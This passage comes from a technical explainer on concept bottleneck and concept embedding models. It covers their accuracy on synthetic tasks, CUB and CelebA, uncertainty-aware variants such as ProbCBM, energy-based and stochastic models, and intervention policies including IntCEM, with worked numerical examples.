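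The true concepts show which side of a dividing line each vector lies on. If both vectors lie on the same side, their angles from the middle of that side are independent and spread evenly between −90° and 90°. On a square chart of all pairs of angles, the pairs more than 90° apart fill two triangles in opposite corners, which together cover a quarter of the area. The label is therefore 1 with 75% probability. If the vectors lie on opposite sides, flipping one of them puts both on the same side and reverses the sign of v₁·v₂, so the probability that the label is 1 is 25%.

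Someone who knows only the two concepts can therefore be right 75% of the time. But the two reference directions are opposite, so the vectors lie on the same side when exactly *one* concept is present. The label follows a noisy XOR pattern:

| First concept | Second concept | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 25% |
| absent | present | 75% |
| present | absent | 75% |
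| present | present | 25% |

The best linear rule on these values picks the more likely label in three of the four rows, so its accuracy is ¾ × 75% + ¼ × 25% = 62.5%. But as in XOR, minimising cross-entropy gives equal odds in every row, which fits the 48% that both scalar models scored.

The CEM's 49-point lead on Dot thus has two sources. A nonlinear label predictor given the true concept values could close up to 27 points of the gap, from 48% to 75%. The other 22 points require information that the true concepts do not contain. Unlike in Trigonometry, confidence alone would not supply it. A probability could indicate how far each vector lies from the dividing line, but not where it lies along the line. Those unknown positions are equally likely to favour either label, so the best guess would not change.

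Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. They reused the three synthetic tasks and gave the soft concept values to several simple classifiers, including decision trees, which can represent XOR. Their own model, which uses concept embeddings to build logical rules, outperformed these classifiers most on tasks such as Dot, where the concept values lack information about the label. Dot therefore requires extra information even when the label predictor is nonlinear.

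### Birds and faces

On CUB, whose 112 concepts are complete, the scalar models were much closer to the other models. The CEM scored 77.1% and the soft scalar model 73.0%, and their intervals overlap slightly (75.9% to 78.1% and 70.4% to 76.3%). The CEM also beat the ordinary network by almost four points.

The CEM's lead of six points over the hybrid is less reliable. The hybrid's interval runs from 64% to 78%, which suggests that at least one of the five runs went badly. In a separate experiment with only 28 of the 112 concepts, the hybrid averaged 77.2% and the CEM 76.8%. There is no obvious reason for a hybrid to do better with fewer concept labels, so unstable training is the more likely explanation for its lower score of 70.7%.

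Absolute scores also depend on the backbone. With the smaller, 18-layer ResNet-18, every model lost accuracy but the ranking stayed the same. The scalar model of Koh and colleagues, built on a different network, had already scored higher on CUB than all of these models, so the 2022 results are useful only for comparing these models with one another.

On CelebA, the CEM and the hybrid had about the same accuracy, 30.6% and 30.2%, and both beat the ordinary network's 26.8%. Concept labels helped even though they added no information to the training data, since the class numbers already encode all six concepts. A plausible reason is that the network had far more examples of each concept than of each class. The training set had about 46 faces per possible class, but each concept is present in 128 of the 256 classes.

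### Fewer concept labels and smaller embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the models on random subsets of the CUB concepts, using five subsets of each size. The scalar models lost accuracy as the number of concepts fell, while the accuracy of the CEM and the hybrid changed little. With a quarter of the concepts, the CEM's accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than with all of them. The researchers concluded that embeddings could greatly reduce the cost of labelling concepts.

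That conclusion holds for label accuracy. A network without concept labels also classifies birds well, so high accuracy with few concepts does not show that the model uses those concepts. With fewer labeled concepts, a person also has fewer to inspect and correct.

A nonlinear label predictor does not make scalar models equally resilient to having fewer concepts. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, a model that applied a small neural network to scalar concepts scored 70.4% on the full CUB task and 56.1% on a version with fewer concepts. An ordinary network scored about 81% on both. This result is the clearest difference from XOR, where a nonlinear label predictor would have been enough.

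Small embeddings were enough. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the embedding size on CelebA and on CUB with 28 concepts. With only two numbers per embedding on CUB, the CEM's accuracy was less than 1.5 points below that of an ordinary network of the same width. With more than four numbers per embedding, its accuracy was stable, and corrections had similar effects at all moderate sizes.

### The information plane

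To explain these results, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much information each bottleneck held during training. They plotted each training epoch as a point on a graph called the information plane. One axis is I(X; Ĉ), the information the bottleneck Ĉ contains about the input X, and the other is I(Ĉ; Y), the information it contains about the label Y. They expected a narrow bottleneck to discard information about the input and, with it, some information about the label.

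In the CEM and the hybrid, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training. In the scalar models it tended to decline, as predicted. But it also tended to decline in the ordinary network, which still scored 99.3% on XOR and 97.6% on Dot. A network can lose information about the input without losing accuracy if that information is irrelevant to the label. The linear layer is a simpler explanation for the scalar models' failure on XOR.

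The estimates themselves are also hard to compare. A network without randomness turns each input into one exact list of real numbers, and the information in such a list about a continuous input is infinite. To get a finite value, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random noise with variance σ² to every number in the bottleneck. The estimate then depends on the distance d between the bottleneck vectors of each pair of inputs, through the term

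exp(−d² / 2σ²).

This term is close to 1 for a pair that the noise makes indistinguishable and close to 0 for a pair that remains clearly separate, so the estimate rises as more pairs are separate. Less noise raises it, and so do more dimensions, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out. They tried to offset the effect of dimension by setting σ² to a hundredth of the number of units. On CUB, that gives a variance of 1.12 for a scalar model and 17.92 for a CEM, so the two models' curves were computed with different amounts of noise.

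The estimate also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Unlike probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, the numbers in an embedding have no upper limit. If they grow during training, the distances between vectors grow too, and the estimate rises even if the embeddings encode nothing new. The rising curves are consistent with embeddings preserving more of the input, but growth in scale could also produce them.

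### The concept alignment score

All the models predicted concepts about equally well. But concept accuracy evaluates only the predicted probabilities, while a CEM's label predictor receives vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore devised the concept alignment score (CAS), which measures how well a concept's representation separates inputs that have the concept from those that do not.

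The calculation starts with one concept and its representation for every test image. A clustering algorithm, k-medoids, sorts the images into ρ groups with similar representations. The homogeneity of these groups is

h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C),

where C is the true value of the concept, Π is the group an image belongs to, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of 100 birds have white wings, so that H(C) is 1 bit. If one group contains 45 white-winged birds and 5 others, and the second group contains the reverse, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain within the groups and h is 0.53. Groups with no mixing would give h = 1. The CAS averages h over all concepts and over many values of ρ, from 2 up to the number of test images in steps of 50.

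| Task | Ordinary network | Scalar, Boolean | Scalar, soft | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Trigonometry | 63.0% | 85.8% | 97.8% | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| Dot | 57.3% | 93.4% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| CUB | 82.1% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 71.7% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The CEM had the highest score on Dot, CUB and CelebA, and came within about a point of the best scalar model on the other two tasks. In practice, even a representation with no alignment scores above zero, because small groups are often pure by chance. If half the images have a concept, sorting them into random pairs gives a homogeneity of 0.5, and groups of one image are always pure. The ordinary network's 57% on Dot therefore indicates almost no alignment.

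The hybrid scored low partly because, for this comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues represented each concept by its own unit together with all the free units. On CUB, that means one labelled unit and 1,680 unlabelled ones, so the free units largely determine which images count as similar.

A more serious limitation is that the CAS cannot detect extra information. Homogeneity falls when a group mixes birds with and without white wings, but not when white-winged birds split into separate groups by species. As a result, the ordinary network scored higher on CUB than both scalar models, although it received no concept labels and they had trained on all 112. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many concepts occur only in certain species, so groups of similar species are also pure in those concepts. The majority vote made concept labels uniform within each species, so a vector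 that encoded only the species would give perfectly pure groups for every concept, as long as each species had its own group.

The embeddings did encode species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mapped the "white wings" embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Birds with and without white wings formed two clear clusters, each containing smaller ones. A bird's nearest neighbours tended to be of the same species. The researchers described this structure as a hierarchy, with the concept at the top level and the label below it. The vector for "white wings" therefore contains a good deal of information about the bird besides its wings, and a high CAS does not show otherwise.

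### Predicting the unlabelled concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck could supply features for new tasks. They trained CEMs and hybrids on 28 randomly chosen CUB concepts. They froze each model and trained a separate linear classifier for each of the other 84 concepts, using all 448 numbers in the bottleneck as input. The classifiers averaged 94.3% accuracy with the CEM's bottleneck and 91.8% with the hybrid's.

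These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" would be right at least 75% of the time. A bird can have at most one concept from each of the 28 groups, so at most a quarter of all the concepts. The difference between the models is still substantial, with the classifiers making about 30% fewer errors when they used the CEM's bottleneck.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this as evidence that the CEM's representations are more interpretable. The result does show that a linear classifier can extract the missing concepts more easily from a CEM. Better species recognition alone doesn't explain the difference, since the two models identified species about equally well. But the result is unwelcome for someone who wants the "white wings" vector to represent only white wings, because the vectors for 28 concepts together contained enough information to predict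 84 others.

### Correct and incorrect interventions

In the intervention tests, a program corrected concepts in random order, choosing the same concepts for every model trained with the same seed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published the results as graphs.

Correct interventions substantially raised the CEM's accuracy on both CUB and CelebA but barely changed the hybrid's. RandInt accounted for part of this difference, since CEMs trained without it responded less to interventions. But hybrids trained with RandInt remained far behind, so replacing an entire vector seems to matter too.

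Scalar models did better than the CEM in one important case. On CUB, which has a complete concept set, soft scalar models trained jointly or independently tended to respond better to correct interventions, and only sequential training gave poor results. The scalar models' advantage fits the design of the task, because the 112 true concept values are enough to identify a species, while the label predictor of a fully corrected CEM still receives vectors that vary between photographs.

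On CelebA the order was reversed. Independent and sequential scalar models improved only slightly as the program corrected their concepts, and the CEM outperformed them by a large margin. This is expected because the concepts leave out two of the eight attributes.

People also make mistakes, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the same tests with deliberately wrong values. The scalar models lost accuracy quickly. The CEM lost little accuracy with a few wrong values, but more as their number grew. They suggest this is probably because the "wrong" embedding still contains useful information about the label. If a birder marks white wings as absent by mistake, a CEM's label predictor still receives c⁻, which depends on the photograph, whereas a scalar model's predictor receives only a false 0.

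The hybrid was the most robust to wrong values and gained little from correct ones because its predictions hardly depended on the labelled concepts. Tolerance of mistakes is therefore useful only in a model that also responds to correct interventions, and of the models tested, the CEM came closest to combining these qualities on both datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues described accuracy after interventions as a measure of user trust, but no users took part. The simulated mistakes fell on randomly chosen concepts, whereas a real birder would more often misjudge concepts that are hard to see, which the model may also get wrong.

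## Probabilistic embeddings and uncertain concepts

A photograph often doesn't show whether a concept is present. A bird's tail may be behind a branch, or its belly may face away from the camera. The CUB labels don't reflect this, because the majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, visible or not. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) proposed ProbCBM in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept, the model outputs the probability that it is present and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.

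### Concepts as distributions

A CEM turns each concept into one point in embedding space. ProbCBM turns it into a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which can be pictured as a cloud of possible points. For each concept c, a small module on top of a shared backbone computes the centre of the cloud, μ, and its variance along each coordinate, σ:

z ~ N(μ, diag(σ))

Here diag(σ) is a covariance matrix with the variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For photographs, Kim and colleagues used 16 coordinates per concept.

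The model also learns two anchor points for each concept, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The probability of the concept depends on which anchor is nearer to a point z drawn from the cloud:

p(c = 1 | z) = s(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)),

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance, s is the sigmoid and a is a positive number that the model learns. The model draws 50 points and averages their probabilities.

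Suppose the anchors lie at 1 and −1 on a line and a is 5, its value at the start of training. Between the anchors, the formula simplifies to s(10z). A very narrow cloud centred on 0.4 gives s(4), or 98%. A wider cloud with the same centre might have half its points at 0.9 and half at −0.1. Those points give almost 100% and 27%, so the average prediction is 63%, which is closer to even odds.

To predict the species, the model joins one sampled point from every concept and passes the result through a linear layer, which produces a class embedding of 128 numbers. Each species has a learned anchor in this second space, and species with nearer anchors receive higher probabilities. The model again averages over 50 draws, so uncertainty about the concepts affects the species prediction.

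Kim and colleagues measure a concept's uncertainty by the volume of its distribution. They compute this volume from the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a diagonal matrix amounts to taking the geometric mean of the variances. The linear layer maps the concept distributions to a class distribution, whose volume gives the uncertainty of the species prediction. Neither calculation needs sampling.

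This measure works only with two anchors. With just a "present" anchor, training would push images without the concept far away from it in no particular direction. Their clouds would grow much larger than those of images with the concept, so volume would partly measure the concept's absence.

Training has two stages. The first fits the concept predictor with the usual cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty that pulls every embedding's distribution towards a standard normal, which stops the variances from shrinking to zero. The second fits the label predictor and, with a probability of 0.5, replaces each concept's sampled point with the anchor for its true value, much as RandInt replaces probabilities in a CEM.

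### Fixed anchors and their price

To correct a concept in ProbCBM, a person replaces its sampled points with z⁺ or z⁻. This reduces the concept's uncertainty to zero and also lowers the uncertainty of the species prediction.

The anchors are the same for every photograph, unlike the active and inactive embeddings of a CEM. Correcting "white wings" therefore puts the same 16 numbers into the bottleneck whichever bird is in the picture. Once every concept is corrected, the bottleneck contains only the true concept values, as in a scalar CBM. Kim and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on CUB, whose concept set is complete, by correcting all 28 concept groups. On reduced concept sets, the missing concepts limit the model's accuracy, as they do in a scalar CBM.

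Before any correction, the position of a concept's embedding distribution still depends on the photograph and can carry information beyond the concept itself. Two-stage training reduces the incentive to encode this extra information, because the label loss doesn't update the concept part of the model. Kim and colleagues nevertheless list leakage as an unsolved problem.

"Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models" compares label accuracy on CUB at two image sizes and on AwA2. For AwA2, it uses only the 45 attributes that are visible in a photograph, which excludes ones such as "fast". The "fixed points" column is ProbCBM with each concept embedded as a point instead of a probability distribution.

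| Task | Scalar CBM | ProbCBM, fixed points | ProbCBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 224-pixel images | 67.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% | not tested |
| CUB, 299-pixel images | 70.8% | not tested | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| AwA2 | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.0% | not tested |

Concept accuracy hardly differed between models, at about 95% on CUB and 97.5% on AwA2. Probabilistic embeddings made no clear difference to label accuracy either, since the 0.3-point gap on CUB is smaller than the variation between training runs. Their value therefore has to come from the uncertainty estimates.

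The CEM's four-point lead on CUB is consistent with its joint training, which encourages the embeddings to encode more than their concepts. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found the CEM ahead on CUB. It scored 80.0%, compared with 74.2% for ProbCBM trained in two stages and 76.6% for a jointly trained version. On AwA2, two-stage ProbCBM and the CEM both scored about 89%. ProbCBM took 2.3 minutes per training epoch in their tests, compared with 1.4 for the CEM and 1.1 for a scalar CBM.

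### Testing the uncertainty estimates

Kim and colleagues first checked the uncertainty estimates on synthetic pictures with clear right answers. They paired the ten digits (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on) and built each picture from four digits, each from a different pair, sometimes leaving one out. When a picture contained a 0, it could not contain a 1, and ProbCBM marked "1" as absent with low uncertainty. When a picture had neither, the missing digit could have been a 1, and the uncertainty was high. Covering the top half of a 7 also raised the uncertainty for "7".

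On CUB they covered a 64 by 64 pixel square at the centre of each photograph, just under 5% of a 299 by 299 image, and counted how often uncertainty rose. It rose in a larger share of photographs for ProbCBM than for the CEM, a scalar CBM, or a scalar CBM with dropout left on at test time to produce varied predictions. For the other models, uncertainty meant the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when a probability is 50%. The test records only the direction of the change, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

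The uncertainty estimates also helped predict mistakes and choose which concepts to correct first. When Kim and colleagues sorted test photographs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, accuracy was lower in the more uncertain groups. When they corrected the CUB concept groups in order of uncertainty, starting with the group that contained the most uncertain concept, species accuracy rose faster than with a random order, though both orders ended at 100%.

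Penaloza and colleagues got a much less favourable result in 2025. In randomly chosen CUB photographs, they found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to make out. For one bird labelled as having grey legs, a scalar CBM gave that concept a probability of 50%, while ProbCBM wrongly gave it a probability of zero, with an uncertainty of only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

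They also covered randomly placed blocks of different sizes in the images and measured how uncertainty changed for correctly predicted concepts. It tended to rise in scalar models, as it should. ProbCBM's scores barely responded, rising or falling with no visible relation to whether the bird was covered.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test. A random block can miss the bird, whereas a central one usually hits it, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because the scalar models responded to the same random blocks. Penaloza and colleagues' ProbCBM was also much larger, with about 90 million parameters compared with 12.5 million in Kim and colleagues' version. Penaloza and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, a training loss that updates the model only where a sampled concept value disagrees with its label. Their result at least means that ProbCBM's uncertainty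 needs checking again whenever someone trains it in a new setting.

The training loss may explain this. No term in it compares the variances with a measure of what the photograph shows. The penalty pulls every variance towards 1 regardless of the image, and the cross-entropy favours a large variance only where similar images have conflicting labels. Such conflicts are rare in CUB because images of the same species share concept labels. If a bird's head is enough to identify its species, a confident prediction about its hidden tail gets the lowest loss.

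When Penaloza and colleagues randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, ProbCBM was extremely sensitive to the errors, although Kim and colleagues had hoped that modelling uncertainty would make it less dependent on correct labels. CEMs were more robust to the errors than scalar CBMs.

A test on text suggests the same conclusion. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, distinguish uncertainty that more training data could remove (epistemic) from ambiguity in the input itself (aleatoric). Their own model, CREDENCE, estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among five concept predictors and aleatoric uncertainty from an output trained on disagreement among human annotators. On restaurant reviews with concepts such as food and service, they measured how closely each model's uncertainty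 scores followed its errors and the annotators' doubts.

| Model | Correlation with prediction errors | Correlation with annotator uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 0.121 | 0.298 |
| ProbCBM | 0.156 | 0.341 |
| CREDENCE (with a small language model, DistilBERT) | 0.251 | 0.742 |

ProbCBM improved only slightly on the scalar model. CREDENCE's 0.742 is less surprising given that one of its outputs was trained directly on annotator disagreement. The result still suggests that a model needs ambiguity labels for its uncertainty to reflect ambiguity.

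### Corrections that spread to other concepts

In ProbCBM, each concept's covariance matrix describes the spread of that concept's embedding. The matrix has no entries linking "yellow breast" to "yellow belly", so correcting one leaves the other unchanged, as in a CEM. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by scoring each combination of concepts and label as a whole.

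Their model, the ECBM, assigns an energy to every combination of an image x, a list of concept values c and a label y. Low energy means that the parts fit together. Three networks contribute:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

The first scores how well the label fits the image, the second how well each concept fits the image, and the third how well the concepts fit one another and the label. Xu and colleagues set the weights λ_c and λ_g both to 0.3. Each concept has a positive and a negative embedding, mixed by the same rule as in a CEM, but the model uses the same learned vectors for every image, as ProbCBM does with its anchors. Each class also has a learned embedding.

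The Boltzmann distribution turns each combination's energy E into a probability proportional to e^(−E). Computing the exact probability requires dividing by the sum of e^(−E) over all combinations, which is impossible in practice because 112 yes-or-no concepts and 200 species give about 10³⁶ of them. Xu and colleagues therefore train the global network by comparing the true combination with a sample of false ones.

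At test time the networks stay fixed and the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest energy. It lets each value vary continuously between 0 and 1, adjusts all of them by gradient descent, and rounds the result. The label can therefore influence the concepts, which it cannot do in an ordinary bottleneck.

When a person corrects a concept, its value stays fixed and the model considers only the combinations that agree with it. Take two concepts, leave out the label, and suppose a photograph gives these total energies:

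| Yellow breast | Yellow belly | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 3.5 |
| yes | no | 4.5 |
| yes | yes | 2.0 |

The two mixed rows have high energies because birds with a yellow breast usually have a yellow belly. Converting all four rows to probabilities gives a 14% chance of a yellow belly. Once a birder confirms the yellow breast, only the last two rows remain, and the probability of a yellow belly rises to e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−4.5)), or 92%.

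On CUB, the ECBM predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 71.3% of photographs, against 39.6% for a CEM and 36.0% for ProbCBM. Accuracy on individual concepts was much closer, at 97.3% for the ECBM and 96.5% for the CEM. Much of the difference in getting every concept right probably arises because photographs of the same species share the same labels, so a model that identifies the species can infer all its attributes, even those of a tail hidden from view. On CelebA, where each face has its own labels, the ECBM got every concept right for 47.8% of faces, compared with 45.7% for the CEM and 47.3% for ProbCBM.

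The ECBM also predicted the species slightly more accurately than the CEM before any correction, at 81.2% against 79.6%. As corrections accumulated, its concepts remained the most accurate, but its label accuracy fell behind that of both the scalar CBM and the CEM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strict bottlenecks of the other two models. The ECBM's bottleneck is not strict because its energy formula includes E_class, which connects the image directly to the label and has over three times the weight of the terms that contain concepts. Corrections don't change E_class, so it can keep favouring the wrong species, as the free units of a hybrid can.

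Concepts can also influence one another without embeddings. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives each concept a single logit and models all the logits together with one normal distribution, whose covariance matrix Σ has an entry for every pair of concepts. The label predictor receives only sampled values of 0 or 1, which is meant to prevent leakage.

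If a person corrects a set of concepts S, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new means of the remaining concepts R:

new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S),

where η_S are the logits that stand for the corrected values. Suppose "mostly yellow" and "yellow crown" both have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and the crown's mean logit is −0.5, which corresponds to 38%. A user marks the bird as mostly yellow. If that moves the first logit up by 2.58, the crown's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06 to 1.56, or 83%.

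Too large a first move would outweigh the photograph's evidence about the crown, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues limit it to the 99% confidence region of the predicted distribution. For one concept with a variance of 1, the move can be at most 2.58. Within that region, they choose the logits that make the corrected values most likely.

When Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested both models on CUB, the stochastic model identified the species correctly 69.9% of the time before any correction, and the CEM 69.6%. When concepts were corrected in order of uncertainty, the stochastic model improved considerably faster, especially over the first few corrections. The comparison puts the CEM at a disadvantage, because they trained it without RandInt so that no model was trained with corrections.

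They also measured calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives concepts an 80% probability, about 80% of them should be present. The average gap on CUB was 3.25 percentage points for the CEM, 2.44 for a scalar CBM with 0-or-1 values and 1.85 for the stochastic model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with concepts supplied by other AI models, the gaps were 7.11, 4.93 and 2.22. The CEM's richer embeddings thus did not make its concept probabilities more trustworthy.

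Like the scalar CBM, the stochastic model is limited when the concept set is incomplete, and its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts.

### When the person is unsure

All these tests assume that the person making a correction is certain. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) examines how CEMs and scalar CBMs handle corrections given as a probability instead of a yes or no. Both models can take a probability as input without modification. In a CEM, a birder who is 70% sure that a bird has white wings sets p to 0.7.

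An honest answer of this kind can make the prediction worse. In photograph A of the earlier example, the active embedding gives the "gull" logit 2 and the inactive one gives −1. If the model already has p at 0.95, the logit is 1.85 and the probability of a gull is 86%. Replacing p with the birder's 0.7 lowers the logit to 1.1 and the probability to 75%. The birder leaned towards the right answer, but the intervention overwrote the model's more confident estimate instead of combining the two.

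Collins and colleagues first simulated uncertainty. In one task, models added up handwritten digits in images that blended several digits together, and the researchers softened the concept values by an adjustable amount to represent uncertainty. CEMs and scalar CBMs trained on certain labels gained much less from corrections that were even slightly uncertain. Training on moderately uncertain labels made CEMs more robust, but too much uncertainty was harmful. The researchers saw similar losses on chest x-rays.

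Real annotators brought further difficulties, because the people who first labelled CUB marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and a model needs a number. The number that Collins and colleagues chose for "probably" sometimes changed a CEM's accuracy dramatically. Someone who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-like or pointed may also be quite sure that it isn't rounded, and spreading that doubt over every beak shape made corrections much less effective.

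To get more exact answers, they asked 89 people to each assign probabilities for all 28 concept groups on two bird photographs, producing 4,984 annotations. CEMs and scalar CBMs had misclassified about half of the photographs. Most annotators were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare colours, but a few were far off. As a group, the annotators set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100.

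CEMs performed poorly with these answers. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, but others changed a right prediction to a wrong one, even when an idealised procedure chose which concept to ask about next. Training on the older, coarser uncertainty labels recovered only part of the lost performance.

The annotators' doubts contain useful information, as Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) found with general-purpose language models in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*. They gave three models a written list of a bird's attributes, without the photograph, and asked them to choose the species from seven to nine candidates. Adding the annotators' original "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to each attribute improved every model's macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all species equally, by 2 to 8 points. For models that also received the photograph, as a CEM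 does, the gain was at most about 2 points.

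## Training a model to use corrections

RandInt picks concepts to correct at random, although a person with limited time would correct the most important ones first. It also doesn't reward a CEM for predicting more accurately after more corrections. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues addressed both problems with the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM). IntCEM adds a small network to the CEM that selects which concept to correct next, and it is trained on sequences of corrections.

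### Choosing the next concept

An intervention policy is a rule for selecting the next concept to correct. Even in scalar models, the policy makes a large difference to how many corrections are needed. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) counted how many individual CUB concepts a simulated expert had to correct to halve the label error. It took 43 in random order, but only 12 when the expert started with the most uncertain concepts, those with probabilities closest to 50%. When the expert corrected whole groups of concepts, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when starting with the most uncertain.

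Uncertainty alone ignores whether a concept affects the label. Shin and colleagues therefore also tested an expected-change policy, which scores concept i as

sᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + pᵢ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ is the current set of label probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are what those probabilities would become if the person marked the concept absent or present. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The policy needs 2k + 2 passes through the label predictor for k concepts, or 226 on CUB, which takes little compute when the label predictor is a single layer.

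*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) proposed Cooperative Prediction (CooP), a policy for choosing which concept to ask about. CooP scores each concept by combining its uncertainty with the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class, then subtracting the cost of getting an answer. For chest x-rays, the cost is 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard the concept is to judge. In one bird photograph, CooP selected the under-tail colour, which was in shadow, and the wing shape, which the closed wings hid. With a fixed order, the first corrections went to features that were easy to see, such as bill shape.

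Chauhan and colleagues compared these policies with an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline tries the true value of every remaining concept and selects the one that gives the true class the highest probability. It can't be used on a new photograph because it needs to know the true class, but that is available during training.

To see how the policies differ, suppose a photograph shows a gull and a CEM with three concepts has a yes-or-no label predictor for "gull". The two middle columns show how much each concept's embedding adds to the logit.

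| Concept | p | True value | Active embedding adds | Inactive embedding adds | Probability of "gull" after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wings | 0.1 | present | 2 | −1 | 92% |
| Black beak | 0.5 | absent | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Webbed feet | 0.9 | present | 0.5 | −0.5 | 45% |

Before any correction, the concepts contribute −0.7, 0 and 0.4, so the logit is −0.3 and the probability of a gull is 43%. The uncertainty and expected-change policies both select the beak. The expected-change scores are 0.11 for the beak, 0.06 for the wings and 0.01 for the feet. The oracle selects the wings, which is the most useful correction. The other two policies miss it because they rely on the model's estimate that the wings are probably not white.

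CooP's measure of expected change can also miss large changes, because it averages the new class probabilities before comparing them with the old one, so rises and falls can cancel out. Correcting the beak would move the probability of a gull to either 21% or 67%, but their average is 44%, almost where it started. The KL version avoids this because both terms are positive.

### One training step

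Each IntCEM training step simulates a session with an expert:

1. The program samples a starting mask, which marks some concepts as already corrected. Each group of related concepts has a 25% chance of being in it.
2. It samples a number of further corrections, T, between 1 and a maximum that rises from 2 to 6 early in training.
3. The policy network receives the current bottleneck and the mask, and gives each concept a probability of being next. The program draws one concept, replaces its p with the true value, and repeats this until it has made T corrections.
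4. The label predictor makes one prediction from the bottleneck at the start of the sequence and another from the bottleneck at the end.

The draw in the third step would normally block training, because a small change in the policy's probabilities usually leaves the selected concept the same and so gives no gradient. IntCEM avoids this problem with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The model selects the concept with the largest weight. It uses this all-or-nothing choice to compute its prediction and the smooth weights to compute the gradient.

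The gradient then carries useful information about each possible correction. Let μᵢ be 1 if concept i has been corrected and 0 if not. The mixing weight is μᵢcᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)pᵢ, where cᵢ is the true value. With a linear label predictor, the logit changes with μᵢ at the rate

(cᵢ − pᵢ) · w·(c⁺ᵢ − c⁻ᵢ),

which is exactly how much the correction would change the logit (2.7 for the white wings). Training can therefore make the policy more likely to select corrections that favour the right label.

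### The three losses

The full loss is

L = L_pred + λ_roll · L_roll + λ_concept · L_concept.

The concept loss is the same cross-entropy as in a CEM, averaged over the concepts and computed from the model's own probabilities. The rollout loss trains the policy to imitate the oracle. If ψₜ is the probability that the policy gave to the oracle's choice at step t, then

L_roll = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln ψₜ.

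The prediction loss combines the errors at the two ends of the sequence:

L_pred = (CE_start + γᵀ · CE_end) / (1 + γᵀ),

where CE is the cross-entropy for the label and γ is usually 1.1. The final answer gets 52% of the weight when T = 1 and 64% when T = 6, so mistakes count for more after a longer sequence.

In the gull example, suppose the starting mask contains no concepts and T = 2. The policy gives the wings a probability of 0.3, the beak 0.5 and the feet 0.2, and the program samples the beak. The beak's true value raises the probability of a gull from 43% to 67%. The policy then gives the wings 0.6 and the feet 0.4, the program samples the wings, and their true value raises the probability of a gull to 97%.

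The oracle would have selected the wings both times, so the rollout loss is −(ln 0.3 + ln 0.6)/2 = 0.86. This loss depends on the policy's probabilities for the wings, whichever concepts the program draws. The label's cross-entropy is 0.85 at the start and 0.03 at the end, so the prediction loss is (0.85 + 1.21 × 0.03)/2.21 = 0.40. The concept loss is 1.03, mostly because of the confident mistake about the wings. For CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the rollout loss and 5 for the concept loss. With these weights, the total loss is about 6.4.

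### Accuracy with and without corrections

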